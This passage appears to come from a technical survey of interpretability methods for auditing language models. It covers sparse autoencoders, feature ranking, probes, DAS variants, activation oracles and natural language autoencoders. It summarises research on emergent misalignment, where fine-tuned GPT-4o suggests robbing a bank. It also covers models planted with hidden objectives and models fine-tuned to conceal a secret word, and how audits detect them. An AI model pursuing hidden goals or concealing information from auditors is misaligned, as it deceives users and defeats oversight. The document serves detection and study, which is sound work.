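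*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for problems where the researcher has an outcome but doesn't know what predicts it. The headline task mentioned earlier is one example. Its headlines come from the website Upworthy, which showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks.

They first trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines. An embedding is a vector that a separate model computes to represent a whole text, so these features describe the texts, not the internal workings of a model under audit. They then selected features with the Lasso, a form of regression that minimises

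(1/N) ‖y − Zθ‖² + λ ‖θ‖₁

for numerical outcomes, with a similar formula for yes-or-no outcomes. Here y holds the N outcomes, Z the feature strengths and θ one weight per feature. Raising λ forces more weights to exactly zero, and the researchers adjusted it until 20 features remained. Because the regression considers all features together, it tends to drop a feature that only repeats what another feature already predicts.

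A language model then described each selected feature, and the description became the hypothesis. To test it, a second language model marked which held-out headlines fitted the description, without using the feature itself. In the headline data, 15 of the 20 descriptions were significant predictors. Headlines that referred to being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer. Across the headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of the 60 descriptions were significant predictors.

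A description can lose predictive power when it doesn't quite match the feature. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. For outcomes between 0 and 1, let S be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property. The S of the description differs from the S of the feature by at most

(1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts without the property)

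Precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. Suppose S is 0.30 for the feature, precision is 0.85, recall is 0.90, and both the feature and the described concept are absent from about 95% of texts. The limit is then 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, so the description must still separate the outcomes by at least about 0.14. If precision were 0.6, the limit would be about 0.42, which is larger than S, so the description might not separate the outcomes at all.

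An alternative is to skip the dictionary and have a language model compare successful and unsuccessful texts directly. Movva and colleagues tested one such method, HypoGeniC, and 20 of its 60 hypotheses were significant. It was slower and more expensive than HypotheSAEs because it checks its hypotheses by having a language model read the training texts. It predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but partly with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating.

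An auditor could run into the same problem. If the outcome is a slant score for each answer, a feature for "argues against sanctions" would predict the score very well without explaining it. Using only the prompts as input would avoid this, but the prompts could also differ in topic or length, and a feature for either might predict the score. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, a 2026 extension of HypotheSAEs, lets the researcher list such properties and select features that predict the outcome after accounting for them. It can't account for properties that nobody thought to list.

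### Ranking by what changed between two models

An auditor who has the model from before and after training can look for features that became more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to explain why fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice on car maintenance, made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on the car advice suggested robbing a bank.

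The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out the bad behaviour, and ranked features by the increase in their average activation. They kept the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each one at a fixed strength. For the most promising features, they then adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. This left the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding these features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

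The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several others were about sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Each feature's number is its place in the first ranking, which was by change in activation. The toxic persona feature was 10th, three sarcasm features were 31st, 55th and 89th, and the remaining six were between 249th and 573rd. This ranking was a good way to discard most of the dictionary, but a poor guide to which of the remaining features mattered most.

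Wang and colleagues repeated the first ranking on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona and the three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so someone who didn't know about the misalignment might have found them by reading through the list. The steering stage required a way to score misalignment, and the researchers don't know how well an unsupervised version would work. They describe their case as relatively easy because the behaviour was already known, a language model could grade it reliably and the fine-tuning was brief.

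*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The fine-tuning also suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. A ranking that counts only increases would put these at the bottom, so it makes sense to examine both ends of the list.

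#### When there is no earlier version

Developers don't always release the model from before the relevant training. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use models from other developers as the comparison. They train one dictionary on four models together, then fit a linear map D that predicts the new model's activation h from the shared feature strengths z. The part this misses is

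r = h − Dz

They train a second SAE on r alone. Its features should describe what the new model represents and the four reference models do not.

To test this, they fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen models to pursue odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse cake. They collected answers to prompts that triggered the objective and to matched prompts that didn't, and ranked the features of the second SAE by the difference in activation. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs, three on each model family. On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once, so an auditor reading the top 20 features would still have found the objective. All of these rankings required prompts that triggered the objective, so the auditor would already need some idea of where to look.

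Subtracting the top six directions while the model was generating text reduced the objective's frequency from 100% to 0%. The frequency stayed at 0% on the control prompts, but that shows little about side effects because it couldn't have gone lower. Wu and Che note that the intervention can make answers generic.

#### Comparing models without a dictionary

A simpler way to compare two models is to subtract their activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged this difference over 10,000 random web texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. They converted the averages into related words and used them to steer the fine-tuned model. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist,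 the steered model wrote about cat coffee.

An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to each model identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the two models and compare their answers did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The chat-only agents did very well on models trained to play a word-guessing game, because those models openly mentioned the game. Comparing outputs can therefore be enough when the change appears in ordinary answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (a 2025 toolkit) applies SAE features to the outputs and found, for example, that Grok-4 asks users for more context much more often than GPT-5.

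The plain difference needs no dictionary or ranking, so an auditor with both models should probably try it first. But because it averages over unrelated texts, it picks up a constant shift and may miss a feature that is active only in certain conversations. Minder and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting on very uniform training data. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. Broad chat training also left little or no trace. The persona features, too, came from narrow fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues say SAEs got them further and faster than simpler methods, but without a direct comparison on the same models, it is hard to know how much the dictionary added.

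### How many useless features pass by chance?

The more features a researcher ranks, the more likely it is that some useless ones will reach the top. Consider an idealized example with a dictionary of 16,384 features and pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair triggers the behaviour and the other doesn't. Suppose a useless feature is stronger on the triggering prompt in half of all pairs, independently each time. The chance that it does so in n pairs out of n is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected number of useless features that pass is

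16,384 / 2ⁿ

About 16 useless features pass with 10 pairs, and the number falls to about 0.03 with 19 pairs. In a dictionary of 2.1 million features, the size Wang and colleagues used, about 2,000 useless features would pass with 10 pairs, and reducing that number to 0.03 would take 26 pairs.

A standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests. Movva and colleagues tested 20 hypotheses at a time, so they required a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. They could correct for only those 20, rather than for every feature in the dictionary, because they chose the features on one set of texts and tested them on another. If they had used the same texts for both, a correction for 20 tests would have been too lenient, because the features would already have been picked from many as the best on those texts. *Interpretable Discovery from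 Unstructured Data* (2025) similarly recommends pairing large-scale hypothesis generation with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses.

In the idealized example, splitting the data doesn't reduce the number of pairs required. Ten pairs leave 16 chance survivors, and nine fresh pairs reduce these to 16/512, or about 0.03, the same as using 19 pairs from the start. But splitting lets the researcher use the second stage for slow checks, such as steering, on a handful of features.

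Real data break the independence assumption. Nineteen pairs made by rewording three questions may behave more like three pairs, and three pairs would let 2,048 useless features pass. A hidden difference between the two sides of the pairs is a worse problem. If every triggering prompt mentions Russia, a feature for the word "Russia" passes every pair, however many the auditor collects. Correcting for multiple comparisons won't remove that feature, because it doesn't pass by chance.

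Features also depend on one another. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their ten persona features were much more similar to one another than those of random features, though not identical. Suppose the 16,384 features came in 1,024 groups of 16 exact copies. The average number of chance survivors after 10 pairs would still be 16, but all the copies in a group would survive or fail together. About 37% of searches would have no survivors, and the rest would have 16 or more, which would look like separate pieces of evidence. Several similar features near the top of a list may therefore amount to a single piece of evidence.

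Most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on both prompts of a typical pair. If these ties count as failures, fewer features survive by chance, so the figure of one half is too high for rare features.

### What a candidate should pass

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether Gemma 2 can recall facts about a person or thing. Their method is a good example of how to test a candidate. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. A feature's score for known entities was the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities.

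Each feature received a separate score for basketball players, films, cities and songs, and was ranked by its lowest score. A feature that scored 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs would rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four. This makes it harder to mistake a feature about basketball for one about knowledge.

Fresh test examples should differ from the old ones in ways that would expose a shortcut. Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after the model's training data ended. As expected, the feature for unknown entities was active more often on these titles and the feature for known entities less often, although some titles may have appeared in earlier text. In the Russia example, the auditor could use the questions suggested earlier, which leave out the country's name, and add questions that name Russia but don't involve its interests.

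An intervention tests whether changing the feature changes the behaviour in the predicted direction. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature for unknown entities, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. They had to add a signal about twice as large as the activation itself, so this result shows only that the direction can cause refusals. They also altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write in that direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction, because the change removes a signal instead of adding an unusually large one.

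Strong steering with any feature can disturb a model, so researchers need to compare the candidate with unrelated features. Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength. Random features are a fairly easy comparison, since most have nothing to do with the prompts. The auditor should also steer with a matched control, a feature that is active on the same prompts about as often and as strongly, such as one for another country's foreign policy. If the control slants the answers just as much, the candidate isn't specific to Russia.

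Because detection scores don't cover the model's output, the auditor should write the description down and use it to predict the answers to new prompts before running the model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. An auditor who loosely described both features as "misalignment" would have made wrong predictions about each.

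These checks need a score for the behaviour, which the auditor may not have if they started only with a contrast between two models. In that case, the auditor first has to read the top features for a behaviour they suggest. A candidate that passes the checks can then serve as the named variable in a supervised search.

### Why a fruitless search does not show absence

A search can fail even when the model has the variable, because the dictionary may have no feature for it, spread it over many features or leave it in the reconstruction error. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, this error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variation in activations, and removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model's choice of verb forms. Their effect score can show that the error matters, but the error has no description to read.

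The ranking can also miss a feature that the dictionary contains. If no prompt triggers the behaviour, nothing makes its feature stand out. Wu and Che acknowledge that in their comparison with reference models, a mechanism present in all of them would look normal, so a bias common to the whole industry would not appear in the second SAE.

Strict rules for excluding chance results can also reject the right feature. In the idealized example, suppose the right feature is stronger on the triggering prompt in only 80% of pairs. It would pass 10 pairs in a row about 11% of the time, and 19 in a row about 1% of the time. Allowing some failures works much better but requires more data. A rule requiring at least 73 successes in 100 pairs would keep the right feature about 97% of the time and let through about 0.04 useless features on average.

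The best way to interpret an empty result is to plant a similar behaviour in a copy of the model and run the same search. If the search misses the planted behaviour, the empty result means little. If the search finds it, the auditor has some reason to think that it would also have found a similar behaviour in the original model. But Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually obvious traces, so a planted behaviour may be much easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

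## Can supervised and unsupervised methods be combined?

If tests show that an SAE feature affects behaviour, researchers can use it to name a variable, and only then label examples of that variable for a supervised method. Researchers have also used labels or measured effects to choose among features already learned, to guide the training of a dictionary, and to train a network that converts a written description into a subspace.

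### Labelling a variable that a feature suggested

The auditor starts with an SAE feature and its description, collects inputs that do and don't fit the description, and trains a probe to distinguish them. For DAS, the auditor also writes a causal model containing the described variable and builds pairs of inputs. A probe or DAS subspace can use any direction in the activation, so it may recover parts of the variable that the SAE spread over other features or left in its reconstruction error.

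However, the labels come from the feature's written description. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) note in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that such descriptions tend to cover some texts where the feature is inactive and miss others where it is active.

Suppose a model slants its answer whenever a policy question affects Russian interests, and one SAE feature tracks this perfectly. The feature is strongest on questions that also name Russia, so a language model that reads the passages that activate it most describes it as "policy questions that mention Russia". The auditor collects 400 questions and labels them by this description, which mislabels any that affect Russian interests without naming Russia.

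| Type of question | Number | Label | Affects Russian interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Russia and affects its interests, such as sanctions on Russian banks | 180 | Yes | Yes |
| Names Russia but doesn't affect its interests, such as teaching Russian novels in schools | 20 | Yes | No |
| Affects Russian interests without naming Russia, such as building gas terminals | 10 | No | Yes |
| Neither, such as school meals | 190 | No | No |

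The description looks good. The feature is active on 180 of the 200 questions that fit the description, and on only 10 that don't. Only 30 of the 400 labels are wrong for the variable the model uses.

Training favours a probe that detects the name "Russia" because it matches every label, while a probe that detects Russian interests matches only 92.5% of them. The name probe would also score near 100% on new questions collected in the same proportions. On a test with equal numbers of all four types of question, it would identify Russian interests correctly only half the time, no better than guessing.

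DAS would probably lead to a different mistake. It would tend to find the subspace that carries Russian interests, but the auditor would label it as representing whether Russia is named. In the auditor's causal model, the answer is slanted if Russia is named, so the predicted answer after a swap depends on whether the source question names Russia. Swapping the subspace that carries Russian interests produces the predicted answer unless the source is one of the 30 mislabelled questions, so this subspace scores 92.5% on random pairs. Swapping a subspace that carries only the name leaves the model's answer unchanged, which matches the prediction about half the time.

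The probe's score depends only on the labels, whereas the DAS score also depends on the model's answers. The failed swaps could help the auditor find the mistake, because the source question in each either names Russia without concerning its interests or concerns them without naming it. If the auditor had collected no such questions, both variables would fit all the labels and neither method would reveal the mistake.

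An easy precaution is to run the SAE on the labelled questions before training anything, and to read the questions on which the feature and the description differ. In this example, these are exactly the 30 mislabelled questions. With a real SAE, the feature could be wrong instead, so the auditor would also need to check how the model answers these questions.

### A trained direction for every description

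Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did something similar for hundreds of concepts in *AxBench*. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes language models' descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the model under study supplied 72 ordinary responses for contrast. At the prices they give, this costs less than a cent per concept.

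Their new method, ReFT-r1, uses these examples to train one direction w, of length 1, that both detects the concept and steers towards it. The strength of the concept at token i is

aᵢ = ReLU(wᵀhᵢ)

where hᵢ is the activation at that token. During training, the method adds a multiple of w to every token's activation:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + m w

Here m is the average of the k largest strengths in the text. The loss is

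L = −Σ log p(yₜ | earlier text, with each hᵢ replaced by hᵢ′) + λ Σ aᵢ

The first sum runs over the tokens yₜ of the training response, and the second over the strengths outside the k largest. If four tokens have strengths 3, 1, 0 and 2, and k is 2, then m is 2.5 and the penalty is λ × 1. The first term is small when adding w makes the response more likely, and the second when only a few tokens have the concept.

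The table gives results averaged over two layers each in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. The steering score is the combined rating described earlier, which runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | What the labelled examples determine | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature that supplied the description | Nothing | 0.695 | 0.165 |
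| SAE feature that best separates the labelled texts | Choice of feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | Direction, trained to detect | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Direction, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | Nothing | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Using the labels to choose a feature closed most of the gap in detection but didn't improve steering. The probe detected concepts as well as ReFT-r1 but barely steered the model, so much of ReFT-r1's advantage seems to come from training one direction for both detection and steering.

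Some of that advantage may come from the test. GPT-4o-mini used the same description to write both the training and the test texts that contain the concept. If the description misrepresents the SAE's feature, the SAE's score falls, but ReFT-r1 still learns the described concept from the training texts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of automatic descriptions partly explain the SAE's poor results.

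Wu and colleagues also released training examples for all of the roughly 16,000 concepts in the Gemma Scope list, along with a ReFT-r1 dictionary comparable in size to an SAE's. A concept has a direction in this dictionary only if the SAE learned a feature for it and that feature's description identifies it correctly. They warn that Neuronpedia's descriptions often concern particular tokens and miss high-level abstractions. A preference for one country's interests is such an abstraction, so it could be missing from the list even if the SAE had a feature for it.

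Researchers can add a concept to a ReFT-r1 dictionary without retraining the rest, so a gap is easy to fill once someone notices it. An auditor who suspects that a model is loyal to Russia could have a language model write the training examples and quickly get a direction for that concept. Without that suspicion, the auditor is limited to the concepts already in the dictionary.

### Choosing features by their effects

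Labels can also be used to choose among an SAE's features without changing their directions. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues did this with a trained mask, which scored below a mask over plain neurons. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method. They trained a linear classifier, with the same kind of penalty as the Lasso, to predict an attribute such as a city's continent from the feature strengths, then kept the features whose weights were above a threshold. This method requires labels for the attribute but no causal model, and it can select features that predict the attribute without affecting the model's answer.

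Arad and colleagues select features by their effect on the output and need no examples of the concept. They first multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to convert its final activation into scores for possible next tokens. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most. They then run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the feature by ten times the strength of the most active feature. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one with the best rank in the model's prediction and compute

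P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature strengthened minus P without it. On a neutral prompt P is normally close to zero without the intervention, so one run per feature is enough.

They also define an input score, the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear among the same 20. One feature from layer 8 of Gemma-2, which is active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost 0. Strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature from layer 22 that promotes words for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Strengthening it by a suitable amount made the model write fluently about a girl with messy hair.

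Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. Few features scored high on both. A description based on the texts that activate a feature is therefore often a poor guide to the effect of strengthening that feature.

They then repeated the *AxBench* steering test on Gemma-2-9B, leaving out features with output scores below 0.1. Compared with their unfiltered rerun, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (about 1.9-fold) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 1.2-fold). The paper's headline figure of a two- to threefold improvement is larger because its baseline is the SAE results that Wu and colleagues reported, which were lower than those from the rerun.

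Each concept in the test came with one feature, so the filtered scores average only the concepts whose features were kept, while the ReFT-r1 scores of 0.630 and 0.401 at the same two layers cover all the concepts. In the random sample, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. Someone who wants a few features that steer well can accept this loss, but an auditor can't assume that the removed features are unimportant.

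The output score is also a poor way to find hidden goals, because it measures how much a feature promotes particular tokens. A preference for Russia might change which arguments the model chooses without making any one word much more likely after "In my experience,". Middle-layer features tended to score low on both measures. Arad and colleagues suggest this may be because they play intermediate roles in the computation. If a goal works through such a feature, this filter would discard the feature.

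Other evidence suggests that the filter is sometimes unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen could remove this same output-score filter with only a modest loss, whereas Arad and colleagues had concluded that the inputs that activate a feature reveal little about how well it steers. The results may differ because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a human label, while Arad and colleagues started from random features and from *AxBench*'s automatic descriptions.

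Ranking features individually can also miss useful ones when an SAE has split a concept across several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares feature directions with the direction of a trained probe. Features close to the probe direction were about equally effective for steering, and choosing only those with the highest statistical scores gave worse results than other selections. A probe could therefore help to find the features that share a concept, but training it requires labels for that concept.

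### Dictionaries with some labelled features

Another approach is to give an SAE labels for the known concepts and leave the rest of the dictionary free. This could be useful to an auditor if the free features still captured variables that nobody had labelled.

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this design on GPT-2. They first fine-tuned the model on questions about 1,000 invented people. Each question was about one of six facts: birth city, birth date, employer, university, subject studied or city of work. The SAE had 10,000 free features and one reserved feature, called a slot, for each type of fact.

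Training has two stages. The first is ordinary SAE training. The second adds three terms to the loss:

L = L_SAE + λ₁ L_align + λ₂ L_corr + λ₃ L_value

L_SAE is the loss from the first stage. L_align is small when the slot for the labelled fact is the most active of the six. L_corr penalises correlations between the slots and the free features, so that information about the labelled facts stays in the slots. L_value is the error of a small classifier that predicts the answer to the question from the slots alone.

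At layer 6, the correct slot was the most active on every test question in familiar wording and on 91% of questions in new wording. The researchers then strengthened the wrong slot to see whether the model would answer a different question. When they strengthened the university slot during a question about a birth date, the model answered "Wesleyan University". At the best strength, 85% of such swaps produced the exact answer for that person in the detailed results, though the abstract reports 94.8%. At five times that strength, success fell to 23%.

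Another test used questions that combine two of 20 relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" Swaps using the trained slots succeeded about four times as often as swaps using an ordinary SAE. They also did better than swaps along a probe's directions, even though the probe classified the relations almost perfectly.

Yang and colleagues note that the one-to-one match between slots and concepts results from the training and may not reflect how the model organises the information. The slots show that the information is available in the activations and that adding their directions can change the answer.

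The evidence about the free features is limited. The main experiments measure the slots in detail but don't compare how well people can interpret the free features, or how many concepts they capture, before and after the labelled stage. Removing the correlation penalty reduced successful swaps from 85% to 5%, so without it, information about the labelled facts leaked into the free features.

Another of the paper's comparisons shows that accurate slots are not evidence of good free features. When Yang and colleagues skipped the unsupervised first stage, the dictionary as a whole became much worse, with reconstruction error rising by 61% and sparsity loss by a factor of almost 13. Yet the correct slot was still the most active on 97% of held-out questions, compared with 95% when they included the first stage.

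The correlation penalty could also damage the free features that an auditor most needs. In the invented example above, naming Russia and affecting Russian interests have a correlation of 0.85 across the 400 questions. If the auditor reserved a slot for "mentions Russia", a free feature that accurately tracked Russian interests would receive a large penalty, and training might weaken it or change what it represents. A hidden variable is quite likely to correlate with a labelled one, because auditors label the concepts they already consider relevant.

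Yang and colleagues cite G-SAE, a similar method developed at about the same time, and report that an early trial of *AlignSAE* with 91 relations also worked. They think their design is best suited to fields such as medicine and law, where experts have already compiled lists of well-defined concepts. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) relies even more on such a list. Before training, its method defines which concepts can be active, and it then trains only the decoder. It needs no sparsity penalty and gives each feature an intended meaning, but a concept that was not defined in advance has no feature of its own.

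### From a written description to a subspace

DAS needs separate training for each variable, and the researcher has to choose where to look. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork, which is a network that sets the parameters of another computation, to make these choices from a written description of the variable.

Suppose the description is "the country of a city", the base prompt is "Vienna is in" and the source text is "I love Paris". The hypernetwork, a transformer with eight blocks, takes the description as input and can attend to the language model's activations on both texts at every layer. It outputs a vector e that represents the described concept in the context of the two texts.

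The vector e first determines which tokens to use. The hypernetwork scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and also scores leaving a base token unchanged. Here it selects "nna", the last part of "Vienna", and "Paris".

The same vector then determines the subspace. HyperDAS has one trained set of 128 perpendicular directions, which is shared by all descriptions. A small network converts e into a vector v, and the method reflects each shared direction φ:

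φ′ = φ − 2 (vᵀφ / vᵀv) v

For example, if φ = (1, 0) and v = (1, −1), then φ′ = (0, 1). Reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the 128 directions stay perpendicular to each other. HyperDAS then swaps the values along these directions as DAS does, and the language model should complete "Vienna is in" with "France".

Training adjusts the hypernetwork and the shared directions so that the swaps produce the labelled answers. An extra loss term discourages the hypernetwork from pairing one source token with many base tokens. Sun and colleagues also hid from the hypernetwork the part of the base prompt that reveals which attribute it asks about. Otherwise, the hypernetwork could learn to score well by intervening only when the question matched the description, without finding a subspace specific to the attribute.

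HyperDAS was tested on Llama3-8B with RAVEL's 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. The score is the average of how often a swap changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others unchanged. The comparison method was multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues had introduced to train for both aims together. Multi-task DAS always used the last token of the entity's name.

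| Method | One model for each type of entity | One model for all types |
|---|---|---|
| HyperDAS | 84.7 | 80.7 |
| HyperDAS with symmetric token selection | 76.9 | 54.8 |

The symmetric version of HyperDAS selects tokens from the base and source texts in the same way. Sun and colleagues introduced it because, if a concept is stored in a particular place, reading it and changing it should both involve that place. When trained separately for each type, it barely beat multi-task DAS, which scored 76.0. It did much worse when one model covered all types.

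The unrestricted version often read a city's attribute from the last token of its name and wrote it to the second-last token. It also used more than one token in 53% of cases. Some of its advantage may therefore come from finding an effective way to change the answer rather than from locating the variable more accurately. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say their restrictions on training reduce it.

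HyperDAS reduces the computation needed to test each hypothesis mainly by automating the search over tokens. For the country attribute, one epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS at a fixed token. Running multi-task DAS separately at 20 token positions would therefore take about eight times as much computation as one HyperDAS run. HyperDAS adds 52 GB of memory regardless of the number of attributes, while multi-task DAS adds 4.1 GB per attribute, so HyperDAS uses less memory when there are 13 or more attributes.

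HyperDAS must be given the description, and its training requires the correct answer after each swap, so someone must already know the country of every city in the data. RAVEL holds out entities or prompt wordings for testing, but not attributes, so these results don't show whether a trained HyperDAS would work on a description that was not in its training data. If it did, an auditor could test a long list of suspicions without training on each one, but would still have to write the list.

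HyperDAS can find an unexpected location for an expected variable. In prompts written in JSON, a structured data format, its interventions in the later layers were often on punctuation, where earlier work had not found attributes stored. The researchers had already named the attributes, so HyperDAS discovered only where the model uses them.

### Tests on variables that nobody specified

None of these experiments tests whether a combined method can find a variable that its designers did not specify. The concepts for ReFT-r1 came from existing feature descriptions, and Arad and colleagues used the same list of concepts in their benchmark test. Yang and colleagues chose and labelled the relations, and Sun and colleagues used RAVEL's attributes. These studies held out texts, people or wordings, so they tested whether a method recognises a specified concept in new examples.

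Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature comes closer to testing whether a method can discover an unknown variable, because nobody specified the feature before the search. But the researchers still needed a known misbehaviour to choose it from the candidate features.

A more practical test is to hide a known variable from the method. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for image models. The researchers trained SAEs without concept labels, then used the labels to check which concepts the features had recovered. One of their measures, coverage, is the share of concepts for which at least one feature reaches a chosen level of precision. The earlier comparisons on known variables lacked this kind of measure. However, the researchers tested only an ordinary SAE, and they knew the concepts themselves.

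The same test would work for a partly labelled dictionary. Researchers could train *AlignSAE* with labels for five of its six facts, remove questions about the sixth from the labelled stage, and check whether a free feature still represents that fact. Comparing this feature with one from an ordinary SAE would show whether labelling the other five facts had helped or harmed it. The test would be more like an audit if the hidden fact correlated with a labelled one, as city of work does with employer.

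## Can activations be described in plain language instead of a fixed list of features?

Researchers fix an SAE's dictionary or a set of probes before an audit starts, so a concept with no matching feature or probe can't appear in the results. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these fixed lists with two methods that put an activation into ordinary words. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, so the auditor still has to think of the question. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe the activation without needing a question. Both methods can express concepts that nobody listed in advance, but they can also produce fluent but false statements.

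### Asking a question about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of a language model to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt gives a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's computation, the method changes the activation h at each placeholder to

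h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the activation the auditor is asking about. The added vector has the direction of v and the length of h, so the oracle can handle activations of very different sizes. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), h has length 5, so the method adds (0, 5) and h′ is (3, 9).

The oracle trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about an instruction in the system prompt, such as one to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven classification tasks. The rest need no labels, because the oracle only has to predict up to 20 tokens of the text before or after the activations.

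None of this training has to include the variable the auditor later asks about. An auditor using an oracle therefore doesn't need to collect labels for that variable, but still has to name it or at least guess what kind of thing it is. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on "taboo" models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, even though it had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. However, Karvonen and colleagues knew there was a secret to ask about. They also wrote two questions for each test and used the one that worked better on separate validation prompts.

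Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. The question can also hint at an answer. If an auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes because this sounds plausible, whatever the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on a single narrow set of questions, which they think probably made both the sensitivity to wording and the invented answers worse.

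### Describing an activation without a question

The NLA, which the same paper introduces, consists of two language models that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a description of the activation. The reconstructor estimates the original activation from the description alone. It keeps the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and a trained linear map converts its final activation into the estimate.

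Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the announcement of the method, explains the reason for the second model. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can grade a description of it directly. The researchers instead count a description as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction. For an activation h and a description z, the verbalizer's reward is

r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. When both vectors have length 1, the reward equals −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.2, and a perfect reconstruction gives 0.

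This reward does not require readable text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer produced nonsense, and in some runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. They therefore added a warm start, fine-tuning both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of passages up to a chosen token. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation at that token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

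The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer generates several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to recover the activations from the descriptions. Training also penalizes the verbalizer for moving too far from how it generated text after the warm start.

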